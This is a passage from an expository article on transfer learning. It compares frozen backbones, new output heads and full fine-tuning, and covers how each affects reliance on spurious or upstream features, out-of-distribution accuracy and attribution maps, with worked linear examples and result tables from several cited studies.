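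In the reverse hybrid, the backbone learned from clean data and only the output layer learned from skewed data. The error was about as low as for the fully clean network. The output layer could hardly use the corner digit, even though the digit matched the class in more than 99% of that layer's training images. The backbone had trained on the same classes with random corner digits and had learned to ignore them. Alice's backbone would protect Bob only if it had learned from her training to ignore the spurious feature in his data.

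Tsoy and Konstantinov changed the training data of one block at a time and found that no single block was fully responsible for encoding or forgetting. In the ResNet-18, the largest contribution to encoding was 66%, and the six blocks' contributions added up to 144%. The largest contribution to forgetting in any of the four architectures was 10%. Because the blocks' effects overlap, retraining one chosen layer is unlikely to remove a shortcut. The best place to intervene also varied with the dataset and architecture.

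The first three blocks of the ResNet-18 accounted for only 3% of the forgetting of the useful feature but 39% of the encoding of the spurious one. A head like Head2Toe can therefore still use the useful feature from these blocks' output, but it can also use the spurious one.

### Retraining every layer can distort good features

Full fine-tuning usually starts from the pretrained backbone and a random head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that while the head is still inaccurate, its errors change the backbone, but only in the directions that vary in the training data. The head then adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

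A two-input example shows how this works. Suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the pretrained backbone outputs $h = x_1 + x_2$, which is ideal. In Bob's training data, $x_2$ is always zero. If he trains only the head, its weight becomes 2 and the model is correct for every input. If he trains both layers by gradient descent, starting with a head weight of zero, the head's weight and the backbone's weight on $x_1$ grow together until their product is 2. They stop at 1.25 and 1.60, while the backbone's weight on $x_2$ stays at 1. The output is then

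$$1.25\,(1.60\,x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1 + 1.25\,x_2 ,$$

which fits all of Bob's training data but responds too weakly to $x_2$.

The weaker response to $x_2$ means fine-tuning has damaged the model if $x_2$ is a useful feature that Bob's photographs happen to lack. But if $x_2$ is the yellow square that Salman and colleagues planted, the correct response is zero, so 1.25 is better than 2. They likewise found that the planted flaw carried over more weakly with full fine-tuning but didn't disappear.

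Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the test data include directions missing from the training data, fine-tuning the whole network gives a much larger test error than training only a new head, no matter how early fine-tuning stops. They also compare the methods on six image tasks, using ten test sets that differ in distribution from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

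| Test images | New head only | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, average of 6 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Shifted distribution, average of 10 | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| Sketches, after training on sketches | 89.4% | 84.5% | 91.6% |
| Photographs, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |

Fine-tuning scored about two points higher than retraining only the output layer on familiar data, but about seven points lower on shifted data. The two shifted test sets where it did better were designed to closely replicate the original data. Fine-tuning could also do better under shift when the pretrained features were weaker.

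The last column shows their remedy of training the head on the frozen backbone first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example above, the head already has a weight of 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so no error is left to change the backbone.

Measurements of the features support only part of the explanation. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images will move more, but its simplest form also predicts that features outside the training directions won't move at all. Training the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001.

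### Does training the head first solve the problem?

A fully trained head can leave the backbone changing too little, because the gradient that reaches the backbone depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the labels, and this gap shrinks as the head improves. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) therefore varied how long the head trained alone. When an ImageNet network was transferred to the STL10 photographs, stopping the head's training before it converged gave the best result. If Alice's backbone represents Bob's feature poorly, he needs the backbone's features to change.

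*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) raises a more basic objection. In its model, the target is a sum of $m + 1$ ReLU features, of which the pretrained network has learned $m$. A head trained on the frozen network gives the old features the wrong weights because they partly make up for the missing one. With 20 old features at right angles to one another, the best head on the frozen network gives each a weight about 4% too high. In this small example, the frozen model relies too much on upstream features because the downstream feature isn't available.

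When full fine-tuning begins, the network learns the missing feature and has to readjust those weights, which disturbs the old features. Training the head first therefore only delays the distortion. Boursier and Flammarion simulated this with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. They measured distortion by refitting the head to the original task after fine-tuning. The distortion was about the same whether or not the head had been trained first, and almost zero when the hidden layer learned much more slowly than the head throughout. Slowing the hidden layer also gave a much lower test error, but training needed many more passes over the data.

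They prove that in the limit of very slow hidden-layer learning, the number of examples needed to learn the new feature grows with the number of inputs but not with the number of old features. The proof assumes that pretraining recovered the old features exactly and left one nearly unused unit free to learn the new one. A backbone that mixes Alice's and Bob's features in every unit could behave differently.

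Fine-tuning can also keep a preference for upstream features. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied a simple linear network in which each input has its own pair of weights, one per layer. Many solutions can fit a small downstream dataset, and the starting weights determine which one training finds. In one limiting case, it finds the solution with the smallest

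$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_i^{A}|} ,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the new model's response to input $i$ and $\beta_i^{A}$ is the response Alice's model had. If her model responded four times as strongly to one input as to another, the same response to that input now incurs a quarter of the penalty. This resembles the advantage that high-variance directions have under a norm penalty on a frozen head. In another limit, training minimises $\sum_i |\beta_i|$, which doesn't depend on Alice's model and favours solutions that use few inputs.

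Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights gives both the strongest reuse of old features and the strongest preference for few inputs. Starting the early layers with smaller weights gives a compromise. They tested this by pretraining a ResNet-18 on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuning it on two others, for 50 random choices of classes. Smaller early weights improved accuracy on the new classes, though accuracy did not always rise with each reduction in weight size.

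Results on real data are mixed. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning did worse than a frozen backbone in 28 of 109 comparisons on brain recordings. Full fine-tuning made the EEGPT model worse in 19 of 24 cases but improved the CBraMod model in 19 of 25. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that training the head first gave the best balance between adapting to each user's data and keeping general knowledge. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that training the head first often reduces performance when there is little training data.

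### Attributions with frozen and retrained layers

These studies compare errors and features, but Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) also compared attributions in *Explaining Translationese*. Their task was to decide whether a German paragraph was originally written in German or translated from Spanish. They first trained BERT, a transformer for text, to predict 108 handcrafted properties of each paragraph, such as word-class frequencies. They then replaced the output layer with a classifier for translations, and either froze the other layers or fine-tuned them.

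| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on the 108 properties, frozen, new linear head | 59.6% |
| The same frozen features, support vector machine | 74.9% |
| BERT trained on the 108 properties, lower half frozen | 67.5% |
| BERT trained on the 108 properties, fully fine-tuned | 89.3% |
| BERT trained on translations from scratch | 89.3% |

Integrated gradients gave similar maps for the fine-tuned model and the one trained from scratch, but very different maps for the frozen model. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning "dissolves" what the network had learned about the handcrafted properties. On this reading, the frozen model keeps relying on upstream features that fine-tuning largely erases.

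The paper also suggests that the handcrafted properties may be a subset of what a network learns from the translation task anyway, which would explain the same results. It cites as support that the fine-tuned model's maps settled early and changed little afterwards. Training a new output layer to predict the 108 properties from the fine-tuned backbone would show whether the backbone still encoded them. The detailed comparison of maps also covered only two example paragraphs, one translated and one original.

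A support vector machine did 15 points better than the frozen model on the same features, so the features don't fully account for the model's low accuracy. Five epochs at a learning rate typical for fine-tuning a whole transformer may have been too little training for a new head starting from random weights.

Fine-tuning also let the model learn new shortcuts. The words "barcelona" and "spanien" (Spain) were among those with the highest average attribution towards "translation", but they indicate the topic of a speech rather than how someone translated it. The fine-tuned model may therefore have stopped relying on Alice's features and started relying on accidental patterns in Bob's data.

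### When unfreezing reduces reliance

Unfreezing reduces reliance on an upstream feature most clearly when that feature varies independently of the label in Bob's data. Suppose the backbone again outputs $x_1 + x_2$, the two inputs are independent with equal variance, and the correct output is now $2x_1$. The best head on the frozen output has a weight of 1, so half the variance in its predictions comes from the irrelevant $x_2$. Full fine-tuning can reduce the backbone's weight on $x_2$ to zero. A head that also reads an earlier layer where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are still separate gets the same result without changing the backbone. The upstream feature also varied independently of Bob's label when fine-tuning removed the yellow square's effect and when retraining more layers improved his accuracy on uncorrelated digits.

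If $x_2$ never varies in his data, fitting that data does not require either method to remove it. If $x_2$ is correlated with his label, both methods may keep it because it helps them fit the training data.

Reading earlier layers takes less computation and storage than retraining them. Evci and colleagues report that Head2Toe needs about 0.5% of the computation of fine-tuning and 1% of the storage per task, because the backbone can serve every task unchanged. But reading more layers also gives the head many more features to choose from, which makes overfitting easier. In Ciernik and colleagues' tests, a plain linear head on all the layers did worse than one on the last layer for pet breeds, flowers, cars and aircraft.

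Full fine-tuning can create features that no pretrained layer had, but it may reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data, as it did with the sketches. Fine-tuning also makes the result harder to check. With a frozen backbone, any difference between Alice's and Bob's attribution maps comes from the heads. After fine-tuning, the coordinate maps differ too, so Bob would have to run every swap test through both networks.
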